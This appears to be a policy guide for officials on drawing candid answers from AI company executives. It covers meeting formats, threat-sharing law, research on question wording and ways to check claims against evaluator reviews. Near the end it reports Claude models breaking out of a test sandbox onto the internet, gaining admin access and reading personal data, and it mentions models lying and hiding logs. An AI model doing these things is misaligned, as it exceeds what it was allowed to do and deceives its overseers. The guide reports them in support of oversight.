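|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Everyone, including rivals and investors | Every word | Plans, early worries and anything that would help rivals |
| One-to-one briefing | A few officials | Whatever the two sides agree, unless Congress or a court intervenes | Scrutiny by people who might spot an omission |
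| Non-attributed workshop | Dozens or hundreds of guests | Ideas, without the speakers' names | Anyone's responsibility for the answer |
| Agreement with an outside evaluator | The evaluator's staff | The findings that the agreement allows the evaluator to publish | Details the company wants to keep private, and sometimes enough time for testing |
| Classified review | Officials and company staff with security clearance | Findings that help the government protect its own systems | Most researchers, smaller companies and the public |

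Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact to a federal agency is a crime, even in a private, informal meeting. Leaving something out is usually legal, though, and a private meeting has fewer people who might notice the omission.

Workshops that don't name speakers are popular because guests can talk without being quoted. In January 2025 Fathom brought 180 leaders from government, business, universities and civil society to Middleburg, Virginia. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025) summarises the discussions without naming the panellists. In a session on the view from the frontier, one panellist predicted that 2025 would be the year of agents. The other said AI models' scores on a mathematics test had risen from 2% to 25% in a few months, and expected that systems might start to outperform the smartest people at many tasks within a year.

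A legislator could have learned something about the general direction of AI from this, but not what any company's next model would do. OpenAI had already announced the 25% score. The panellists were more specific about what they wanted from government, such as a classified facility for testing models. With 180 people at the event, a careful executive would probably have assumed that any secret would get out. Fathom thinks many of the best insights came from dinners and corridor conversations that its summary leaves out. The executives may have been more candid there, but that would have helped only the people they were talking to.

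An outside evaluator can investigate in more depth, but the agreement has to give it enough time as well as access. Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, notes that limited time has made it hard for some evaluators to reach firm conclusions. He adds that the government's classified benchmarking seems to have no role for outsiders.

Officials can combine private and public settings. They might discuss an unreleased model's hacking ability privately with an executive in March, then ask the executive at a public hearing in June to confirm the parts that no longer need protection. The executive would know in March that a misleading answer could be embarrassing in public later, and the company would have time to fix any security flaws the model had found.

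### A decade of protection for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a useful test of whether legal protection is enough to get companies to share information. Before Congress passed it, company lawyers in almost every industry advised against sharing information about cyberattacks, for fear of lawsuits and competition law. According to Lawfare, these fears discouraged sharing even if the risk was small.

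The Act covers technical signs of an attack, such as the method an intruder used, and defences against it. Companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from lawsuits and can share this information with each other without breaking competition law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They keep their rights to trade secrets, and the information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Companies still can't use the law as cover for coordinating prices or products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US*.

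The U.S. Code also exempts the information from state and local records laws, the kind that worried the AI vendors. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act gives agencies no power to make a contract depend on it. But an exception printed alongside *Protection from liability* (2015) in the U.S. Code lets regulators use what they receive to inform new cybersecurity rules.

This addresses nearly every legal concern on the vendors' list. The Department of Homeland Security also built a free system, Automated Indicator Sharing, that lets participants' computers exchange the information in real time. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, gives the number of participants.

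| Year | All participants | Participants outside the federal government | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The tenfold recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. The earlier collapse happened after a federal agency that had shared about nine million items stopped taking part. The volume of sharing is therefore a poor measure of how willing most companies were to share.

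The Act's protections were in force throughout this period, so their absence can't explain the fall in participation. The inspector general blamed poor recruitment. Other auditors found that many items lacked the context people needed to use them, which would give companies little reason to contribute.

Legal protections also didn't end every company's fears. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies, found that some companies still expected trouble with regulators or competition law if they cooperated. Senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall any criminal case that had used information shared under the Act as evidence, but the Justice Department doesn't track such cases, so there may have been some.

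These figures cover only one system, and companies also share threat information by email and through industry groups. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the Act had helped, partly because companies previously had no convenient way to share with the government. The protections may well have been necessary to get sharing started, even though they couldn't sustain it.

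The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until the end of January, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Bureaucracy Times reports in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) that it has lapsed twice in all.

Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance helps companies share intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This fits the idea that companies with established relationships can manage for a while without legal protection, while newcomers need it more. But it is one person's impression, and his members were already committed to sharing.

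The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House has passed a defence bill, with the support of 35 business associations, that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long extension because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. AI executives would have good reason to ask how long a legal protection will last before relying on it.

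Even a permanent version wouldn't cover most upcoming capabilities. If an unreleased model found a flaw in hospital software, the details would probably qualify for protection. A forecast that next year's model will find hundreds of such flaws probably wouldn't, because it doesn't describe a particular threat. Daniel thinks the current definitions could cover much of what's needed for AI, but he would add subjects such as distillation attacks. In these attacks, someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

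### Who pays for secrecy

Private arrangements suit large developers better than small ones, because large developers can afford lawyers and staff with security clearances. A small developer can't look up whether the August framework applies to its model, because the framework is unpublished. Its larger rivals learn about officials' concerns in meetings, so it may find out about them later than they do.

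Companies that need to defend themselves can also lose out. The June order lets the government help developers choose which "trusted partners" get early access to a powerful model. Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Jam Kraprayoon notes that small contractors make up roughly 80% of the defence industry's suppliers and often can't afford strong security. If the warning is classified, contractors that aren't trusted partners may not learn of the danger until the model is released.

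Cybersecurity officials have already had this problem. Treasury staff told their inspector general that classification made threat information much less useful, and that declassified versions often arrived without any context. In 2024 Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency stopped sharing classified indicators after deciding that the results didn't justify the cost.

The public also cannot judge whether a company was candid. Officials can partly address this by agreeing in advance on a short public summary that describes the danger but not the method, much as OpenAI's August warning about Astra did.

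### Agree on terms before the meeting

1. Send the company a list of subjects and of everyone who will attend, including their employers and any shares they hold in AI companies.
2. Ask for legal objections in writing. For each one, the company should name the rule and suggest the smallest change that would solve the problem. "We can't discuss that" may turn out to mean "we can't discuss launch dates in front of Google".
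3. Choose a setting for each subject. Test results might go to an evaluator and plans to a private briefing, while the company's general policy can wait for a hearing.
4. Write down who can see the notes, what they can use them for and when the secrecy ends. A sensible limit might be the model's release or six months, whichever comes first.
5. List what nobody can promise. Officials may have to obey a court order, act on an immediate danger or ask for a delay.
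6. Decide who will write the record, how quickly the company can correct it and what the public summary will cover.
7. If the company still won't discuss a subject, record the subject and the reason it gave.

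## Write the questions

An official who has agreed terms with a company still has to decide what to ask. Experiments on wording suggest asking specific questions that assume there is something to tell. In one experiment, every respondent admitted that a company had received complaints when asked how many there were, but only 12% did so when asked an open question about the company's culture.

None of the people in these experiments ran an AI company. Executives have lawyers and rehearsed answers, so the experiments are more useful for spotting bad questions than for predicting how much executives will reveal when asked a good one.

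### Start with the facts worth having

Officials can start from the list of 15 questions that Charnock and colleagues wrote about companies' internal models. The questions cover what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply to them and how the company governs them. The four about capabilities are the most relevant here.

| Question | What outsiders could learn | What the company risks | How to reduce the risk |
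|---|---|---|---|
| How is each internal model related to the public ones? | What safety training it probably had, and which models are shaping their successors | Rivals may learn of a new training run long before release | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay |
| What does it score on a few public tests of AI research skills? | Whether its abilities have suddenly jumped | Running the tests reliably takes work and computing power | Report after each major update or every 90 days |
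| What share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to internal ones? | How capable the models may be in practice, and how fast AI is taking over research | Rivals may see the company's priorities and speed up | Publish a rough summary and give regulators the details |
| Broadly, how do the internal models' abilities differ from the public ones'? | Whether there has been a big step in an area such as hacking | Little, in the paper's view | Keep the answer general |

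If there is time for only one of these questions, the last is probably the best choice. Charnock and colleagues include it in a shortlist of four questions that are useful and place little burden on companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies already cover internal models that go well beyond earlier ones, so someone at either company may have written the answer down.

The word "broadly" weakens the question because "somewhat better at coding" would be a true answer. An official can get a more specific answer by naming a few areas and asking for an example in each, such as the hardest hacking task that the internal model has completed but the public model can't complete.

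Another question on the shortlist is what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answer describes the company's procedures and is also a clue to what its models can do. If reviewers used to check every change and now check one in ten, the company either trusts its models much more than before or has become careless, and an official would want to know in either case.

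The list covers only models that already do sensitive work such as AI research, so it leaves out models that are half trained or only planned. The best models may also already score close to the maximum on the public tests it suggests, so those tests couldn't show a large improvement.

### Set the dates before anyone knows the results

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that every three months companies should publish their best internal scores on tests of hacking, software engineering and autonomy.

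The main advantage of fixed reporting dates is that executives would no longer choose when to speak. Suppose a company's best score on a hacking test is 40% in January, 45% in April and 78% in July, and it plans to release the new model in October. At present, the public might not hear about the jump until October. With fixed dates, it would hear in July. People would also notice if the company skipped its July report, whereas now they don't expect one.

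A company could still get around a fixed date by running its most revealing test the day after. It could also test a strong model with little effort, so a low score may only mean that nobody tried very hard, as with Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Officials should therefore ask for results from every model that staff have tested, including unfinished ones, along with the dates, the number of attempts and the computing power used.

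Charnock and colleagues would also have a company report early whenever its use of its internal models changes significantly. News that would otherwise wait until July could then come out in May, but the company would have to decide which changes are significant. One possible rule they mention would require a company to report any change that undermines its published safety argument.

Cotra would accept scores published at release if companies guaranteed that their internal models weren't much more powerful than their public ones. OpenAI could hardly have given that guarantee in 2026, since it published results from a stronger model within a week of releasing Astra.

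She also doubts that benchmark scores alone would lead anyone to raise the alarm. Scores on each test rise quickly and level off near the maximum, and then researchers write a harder test. If a company's staff started making discoveries faster than before, that would be a clearer sign of danger, though a late one. Cotra would also like companies to report their most worrying incidents, such as a model lying about something important during real work and covering up the logs.

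Answers about the speed of research are harder to get than test scores. A company has a reason to keep quiet either way, because reporting rapid progress attracts imitators and reporting slow progress may put off investors. Cotra suggests that a third party could combine the companies' figures into an industry total, but she admits that with so few companies, people could guess each one's figures. It therefore makes sense to ask for test scores on a public timetable and to ask about the speed of research in private meetings.

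### Assume that there is something to tell

Someone who wants to know about noise before renting a flat might ask the landlord a general question ("How are the neighbors?"), one that assumes there is no problem ("The neighbors are quiet, right?") or one that assumes there is a problem ("How noisy are the neighbors?"). *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) compared these three types of question in four experiments.

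In one experiment, 101 people at an American business school played hiring managers. Each got $5 for taking part and another $1 if a job candidate, secretly working for the researchers, accepted an offer. The managers' briefing said that the firm paid well, but that junior staff felt abused, had sued it and were still complaining. Some candidates asked what the manager could tell them about the current culture. Others suggested that there had been no major complaints since the lawsuit, and the rest asked how many there had been.

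Another experiment had 219 people sell a used iPod through an online chat for a share of the price. The iPod had frozen twice and lost all its music. The buyer was really a script that either asked what the seller could tell it about the iPod, suggested that the iPod had no problems, or asked what problems the iPod had.

| What people could admit | General question | Question assuming no problem | Question assuming a problem |
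|---|---|---|---|
| Bad habits at work, in an imagined interview | 0% | 19% | 28% |
| Complaints from staff, in a meeting with a candidate | 12% | 39% | 100% |
| A faulty iPod, in an online sale | 8% | 61% | 89% |
| Personal email or social media at work, in an imagined interview | 1% | 7% | 30% |

The percentages are lower for the imagined interviews partly because some people had nothing to admit. In the other two experiments, everyone did.

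Managers who were asked the general question filled their answers with good news. Nearly three-quarters mentioned the firm's new system for tracking complaints, compared with under half of those asked how many complaints there had been. Some brought up free coffee and casual Fridays. But the managers asked the general question didn't rate themselves as any less honest than the others did, so they may have felt they had answered it.

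An AI executive who is asked "What can you tell us about safety?" can talk about a new safety team or a research grant without saying what the next system can do. "You haven't seen anything alarming, have you?" sounds friendly but makes "no" the easiest reply, so it is better to ask "What is the most alarming thing you've seen?"

Minson and colleagues think wording matters because people use it to judge the person asking. Sellers thought buyers who mentioned problems knew more, and buyers who assumed there were problems were more determined to find out about them. These impressions accounted for part of the difference in honesty. An official can legitimately create the same impression by learning enough beforehand to name a particular test or incident.

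A question that assumes a problem can backfire if the problem is unlikely. In the fourth experiment, people rated an interviewer 4.85 on average after a general question, 4.30 after one that assumed they used personal email or social media at work, and 3.77 after one that assumed they played online games at work. Playing games at work is much less common, and hardly anyone admitted to it. Officials can safely assume that a frontier developer has an internal model better than its public ones. They may have less reason to assume that the model has deceived its testers, so they could ask how the company looked for deception and what it found.

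The experiments didn't test a neutral question on a specific subject, such as "Have there been any complaints since the lawsuit?", which might work nearly as well. The participants were also strangers of roughly equal status, and a chief executive may react differently to a junior official.

A bigger difference is that everyone in these experiments wanted to hide something embarrassing, whereas AI executives sometimes want to exaggerate. "What amazing things will your next model do?" also assumes that there is something to tell, but executives will probably answer it with an advertisement. When they may be exaggerating, the question should assume a limit, such as "What did you expect the new model to manage that it still can't do?"

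General questions are still useful when officials don't know what to ask about. Officials can reasonably end a meeting by asking "What should we have asked you?" if they have already asked their specific questions.

### Don't count on a casual setting

An executive might tell an official more over dinner. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) found that people admitted more in casual settings, but only if they weren't already thinking about privacy.

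In one experiment, 200 students answered questions about 15 sensitive subjects, such as drug use and reading other people's email. Those who used a web page titled "How BAD Are U???" with a cartoon devil said yes to 28% of the questions on average, compared with 21% for those who used a plain page and 17% for those who used an official-looking page with the university's crest. Other students rated the devil page as much less secure than the official one, so the casual page encouraged people to reveal more where doing so was probably riskier.

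In a later experiment with 769 people, some participants first practised spotting fraudulent emails, which reminded them about privacy, while others identified endangered fish. Among those who identified fish, the devil page got more admissions than the official one (33% versus 29%), but among those who practised on emails, the two pages got about the same.

AI executives are more like the people who had just been looking at fraudulent emails. A chief executive sitting next to a lawyer is unlikely to forget about confidentiality, even in a casual setting. The experiments were also about personal secrets, and the researchers couldn't check whether the admissions were true.

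John and colleagues cite earlier research in which promises of confidentiality made people less willing to answer, perhaps by reminding them that answering was risky. This is a poor reason to drop written terms for a meeting with an AI company, because the company's lawyers will think about confidentiality anyway. But officials can settle the terms by letter beforehand and begin the meeting with the subject they want to discuss.

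Another of the experiments is more useful for writing questions. In it, 890 visitors to the New York Times website answered questions about 16 kinds of behaviour. Some said whether they had done each one. Others rated how unethical each one was, using one scale if they had done it and another if they never had. 13% of the first group admitted cheating on their taxes, compared with 22% of the second group.

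In both sets of experiments, people found it easier to admit something when they were asked about a detail rather than whether it had happened at all. An official might therefore ask "When a model has got around one of your safeguards, how did you find out?" instead of "Has a model ever got around your safeguards?", even though this may seem to contradict the advice to be direct.

### Ask for an account before making accusations

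*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 experiments on how styles of police questioning affect confessions. Most of the participants were American college students. The experimenters knew whether each "suspect" had done something wrong, so they could tell true confessions from false ones.

The experiments compared three interviewing styles. Accusatorial interviewers assume the suspect is guilty, reject denials and may exaggerate or invent evidence. Information-gathering interviewers build rapport, ask for a full account and choose carefully when to present their evidence. In direct questioning, the interviewer simply asks whether the suspect did it.

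Compared with direct questioning, information-gathering interviews multiplied the odds of a true confession by about 2.4. If 40% of guilty people would confess under direct questioning, about 62% would confess in an information-gathering interview. The odds of a false confession were about 4.4 times as high in accusatorial interviews as in information-gathering ones. Accusatorial interviews also seemed to produce fewer true confessions, but this difference could have been due to chance.

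An earlier version of the review included five studies of real police interviews. Both the accusatorial and the information-gathering styles got more confessions than direct questioning, but these studies couldn't establish how many of the confessions were true.

An interviewer can be friendly and still elicit a false confession. Some use a "soft sell", offering excuses for the crime or hinting at leniency. This led to more false confessions than information-gathering did, although Catlin and colleagues advise caution about that part of their analysis. An official who tells an executive "Any company would have kept this quiet, and nobody will mind" is being kind but also suggesting an answer.

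Coached executives are unlikely to confess to something they haven't done, but they might go along with an official who insists that their next model must be dangerously powerful, since that makes the company sound impressive. The student suspects also had to admit or deny a single act, while an executive has to explain a complicated and changing situation. The experiments still support asking for a full account first, but the size of the effect on an executive could be quite different.

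### Show some of what you know

Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War, was friendly to captured Allied airmen and talked as if he already knew most of what they could tell him. He made claims that they could confirm or correct, and rarely pressed them for information. The Swedish psychologist Pär Anders Granhag and his colleagues have tested this technique on people playing informants who had to decide how much to reveal. Those questioned this way generally gave away more new information than those asked direct questions, and they tended to underestimate how much they had given away.

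Asking questions that assume the new model exists fits the finding that iPod sellers were more honest with buyers who seemed well informed. An official could say, "We understand that your staff started using the new model in August. What has changed since then?" The executive can correct the date, and the meeting doesn't have to begin by establishing whether the model exists.

Officials shouldn't pretend to know things they don't, though. An executive who notices will probably trust them less. And if executives leave a meeting having said more than they meant to, their lawyers will find out from the notes and make them more careful next time. This matters more for an official who will need the company's help again in three months than it did for a wartime interrogator.

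An official who displays knowledge can also reveal to an executive what the official hasn't discovered. Information-gathering interviewers avoid this by holding back some evidence until they have heard the suspect's account. An official might mention a model's published test results at the start, but ask about the company's plans before bringing up its recent orders for computer chips. To keep this fair, the official can tell the company beforehand that suppliers are also providing information.

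### How executives avoid questions

Earnings calls, where company leaders take questions from financial analysts, are better evidence about coached executives. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) used linguistic analysis in *Non‐Answers During Conference Calls* to identify responses that didn't answer the question. They examined nearly 1,800 managers' responses from 2003 to 2016 to build the method, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions*.

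About 11% of questions got a non-answer, a rate that was stable over time and similar across industries. Managers were more likely to avoid a question if it was negative, uncertain or complex, or if it asked for more detail.

That may not count against the kind of question that worked on the iPod sellers. Analysts may ask negative and detailed questions precisely when a company has something to hide, so the wording may not be what causes the non-answers. A vague question might also get a fluent reply that tells the analyst nothing, and a method that looks for explicit non-answers could easily miss it. A refusal is more useful than such a reply, because an official who hears "We don't discuss that" at least learns which subject to pursue.

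The result for complex questions is easier to act on. If an official asks about test scores, release dates and safeguards in one question, the executive can answer only the easiest part and still sound cooperative. Asking about one thing at a time and waiting for the answer is better.

An earlier draft, *Non-answers during conference calls* (2019), found that firms were less willing to disclose information when they faced more intense competition, and more willing before they raised capital. OpenAI has fierce rivals and has filed to sell shares, so it may talk readily about how good its models are while withholding anything that would help a competitor.

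Investors seem to punish evasion. In *Analysis of earnings calls*, Wöbbeking examined 1.2 million answers and found that share prices fell shortly after executives dodged questions or gave muddled replies. Some of those companies may have had bad news that would have lowered the price anyway. Still, an executive who dodges a question in a private briefing faces no immediate fall in the share price, so officials need to keep a written record of what the company refused to discuss.

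Earnings calls are a limited guide because they are public, mostly concern finances and involve analysts who may want to stay on good terms with the company. They show how executives behave when they don't want to answer, but an AI executive in a confidential meeting might avoid more or less than 11% of the questions.

### Be polite and direct

Officials may avoid direct questions because they don't want to spoil a friendly meeting. A review of research by Hart and VanEpps, one of Minson's co-authors, suggests that people exaggerate the risks of asking sensitive questions (Medical Xpress, 2023). Hart thinks the right question can even improve a relationship, because it can signal that the asker cares. In the mock job meetings, managers rated candidates about equally highly whichever question the candidates asked.

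The case for non-confrontational engagement is a reason to ask politely, but a polite question can still be hard to avoid. An executive can answer a hostile question like "Why should we believe anything you say about your AI?" without giving a single fact. That is harder to do with "Thank you for coming. What is the hardest thing your newest model has done without help?", which assumes that the company has a newer model that has done something hard, but not that anyone has done anything wrong.

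The official's reaction matters too. Yip and Schweitzer (2025), in *How to Phrase Your Questions When You Need Honest Answers*, describe a manager who won't tell an employee that promotion is impossible, for fear of upsetting them or causing a conflict. An executive might soften bad news for the same reasons. If an official looks horrified at the first worrying test result, the executive may be less willing to mention the second.

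### One vague question rewritten four ways

Suppose an official plans to ask, "What can you tell us about your next model?" An executive could reply that it will be safer and more useful than the last one, and stop there. Four better questions ask separately for a measured result, an early sign, a plan and a forecast:

1. "What is the highest score that any of your models, released or not, has reached on this hacking test, and when did it reach it?"
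2. "What has the model you are training now done that most surprised your staff?"
3. "When do you plan to let staff use your next model, and what will they use it for first?"
4. "How likely is it that one of your models will be able to do each of these five tasks by 1 June?"

An executive could evade the question about scores by giving a true figure from a model whose safeguards made it refuse half the tasks, or by saying that the newest model hasn't finished its tests. The official can ask for the best score with safeguards switched off, and for any partial results. If the executive doesn't know the figure, the company can send it within a week.

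An executive may answer the question about surprises with a story about the model writing a good joke, or with "It's too early to say", which could be true in the first week of training. A useful follow-up is "Which result has made you change your plans, your security or your tests?" An action, such as OpenAI's pause in some internal work over Astra's hacking abilities, shows more clearly than an anecdote that the company took a result seriously. The executive may not have heard about the latest results, so the person who runs the tests should also be in the room.

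The obvious way for an executive to avoid the question about plans is to say "We have no date to announce", which answers a different question. "We haven't decided" may be honest, but the official can then ask what the company has to decide next, who will decide and when. The phrase "next model" also leaves a loophole, because an executive could decide that a variant of an existing model doesn't count. OpenAI, for example, was slow to settle whether Astra was GPT-6 or a variant of GPT-5. The official can avoid this problem by asking about any model more capable than the company's best public one, whatever its name.

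An executive who wants to avoid being wrong can answer 50% to all five forecasts, or give a personal opinion that differs from what the company expects. It helps to ask for the estimate the company uses in its own planning and what would change it. The tasks also need to be precise. It is much easier to agree on whether a system can "break into this practice network without human help in at least five out of ten attempts" than on whether it has "become good at hacking".

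The questions about scores, plans and forecasts are worth sending a few days ahead, because an executive is unlikely to know all the details offhand and engineers can use the time to find them. Advance notice also gives lawyers time to polish the answers, so the question about surprises is better saved for the meeting, where the official can ask a follow-up before anyone has prepared an answer to it.

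## Check what the executive said

After the meeting, an official can compare the executive's answer with later events, outside evaluators' findings, what staff say and what the company has told other audiences. In 2026, checks like these revealed a hacking incident that Anthropic had missed and showed that its public report understated how much its research had sped up. An unchecked answer is worth much less. If an executive says that no big advance is coming, the official should usually become only a little less worried, even if the meeting was friendly.

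### Compare what different audiences heard

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic spent the summer trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were under control. Both messages can be true, but a company has reason to leave different things out of each. It helps to collect statements about the same model from the same few weeks and to list facts, explanations and forecasts separately.

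Anthropic's accounts of Mythos hold up fairly well. In late March 2026 someone found draft announcements that the company had accidentally left exposed. According to SmarterX, the drafts described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, called it "extremely autonomous" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) and said it could find security flaws and write the code to exploit them.

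The private warning, the drafts and the announcement all described the same danger, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was frightening officials with claims it wouldn't repeat to customers. The timing is less impressive, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company first had models of this class in February.

Anthropic's accounts of some hacking incidents are less consistent. On 30 July the company announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during three cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the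 company later walked the letter back, in a list of complaints reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied that the company could have handled this better.

Investors got a blunter account than the reassuring one legislators received. Anthropic warned in its share-offering papers that four of its models had got onto the internet and broken into outside sites, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху*. One of them had obtained administrator access, changed system settings and read a user's personal information. Companies have a legal reason to disclose such things to investors, who can sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out. A prospectus is therefore a good place to look for what has already gone wrong, but a poor guide to what is likely to go wrong next, because lawyers include almost everything that could.

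Figures that seem to contradict each other may measure different things. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff made quick guesses that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The evaluator METR considered these polls very weak evidence. The company's document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration of progress at 1.7 times, and METR later put it at 1.9. These lower figures describe how fast benchmark scores are rising, not how productive staff are.

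The small gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is more useful to an official. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. A company that describes only its public models can therefore understate its rate of progress even if all its numbers are correct.

Remarks to staff are also worth collecting because they often leak. In March Altman told OpenAI's employees to expect a "very strong model" within weeks that could "really accelerate the economy". Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that in June he told them about the government's request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, two days before OpenAI told the public. An official who has heard "nothing dramatic soon" from the same executive could reasonably ask what changed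 between the two conversations.

### Score the predictions that have come due

An executive's past forecasts can show whether the next one deserves much weight. The table scores seven well-known predictions by the heads of AI companies.

| Who and when | Exact words | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023, to the Senate | Within two to three years, a "substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" for a biological attack | July 2026 | Too vague |
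| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Miss |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Too vague |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In "three to six months", AI "is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Probably a miss |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In 12 months, AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Miss |
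| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Hit |
| Altman, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Hit, by OpenAI's own account |

Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code shows why exact wording matters. He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was clearly wrong. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. But in June 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its code at only "more than 80%", and it would probably have given a higher figure if the share were well past 90%.

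Amodei's warning to the Senate matters most to officials because it concerns a dangerous ability. It is also one of the hardest to score. Amodei has since written that Anthropic saw concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and that it blocked possible attempts to misuse them for weapons. This supports the warning, but almost any outcome would have been compatible with "a substantial risk".

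Altman's prediction about novel insights came true when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models proved famous open conjectures. OpenAI's research intern goal is harder to judge. OpenAI has declared it met, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted. But OpenAI set the goal, chose the test and graded the result itself, and people can disagree about what an intern should be able to do. The success rates it published in November at least let outsiders see what it counted.

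These predictions are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often executives are right in general. They are also the wrong evidence for judging what executives tell regulators in private. All of the wrong predictions were too early, which is the mistake we would expect from people who want to impress customers and investors. An executive meeting privately with a regulator may be tempted to understate what a system can do. Officials therefore need their own record of private answers, and shouldn't assume that someone who exaggerates in public also exaggerates in private.

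Numbers make the scoring fairer. Suppose an executive says the chances that the company's best model will manage five hacking tasks by 1 June are 90%, 70%, 60%, 20% and 10%. The model manages the first two and the last. For each task, the official takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the model succeeded, 0 if it didn't) and squares it:

0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.31, and 1.31 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.26.

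This average is called a Brier score, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time, which takes no knowledge, would score 0.25, and the executive did slightly worse. Most of the error comes from the task the executive had almost ruled out. That mistake would also hurt an official most, because nobody would have prepared for a system that could do the task.

### Ask what the evaluators saw

Among outside evaluators, METR has the most published experience checking AI companies' claims about internal models. It runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR isn't completely independent of these companies, because they could stop providing both.

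In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

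After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report would have been too confident in that monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. Only someone who could see both versions could apply this second test of candour.

The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the one document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact anything but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

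In a second, much deeper project, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, it had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models' results, and it interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

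METR had also seen both versions of the August report's discussion of automated research. It judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

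Days later, Anthropic decided that its new Mythos 5.2 model did not trigger its threshold for this kind of risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argued that the company couldn't be confident of this after METR's findings. METR's estimate included a newer internal model, so it doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's decision, but Mowshowitz points out that the two models are reasonably close in ability. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

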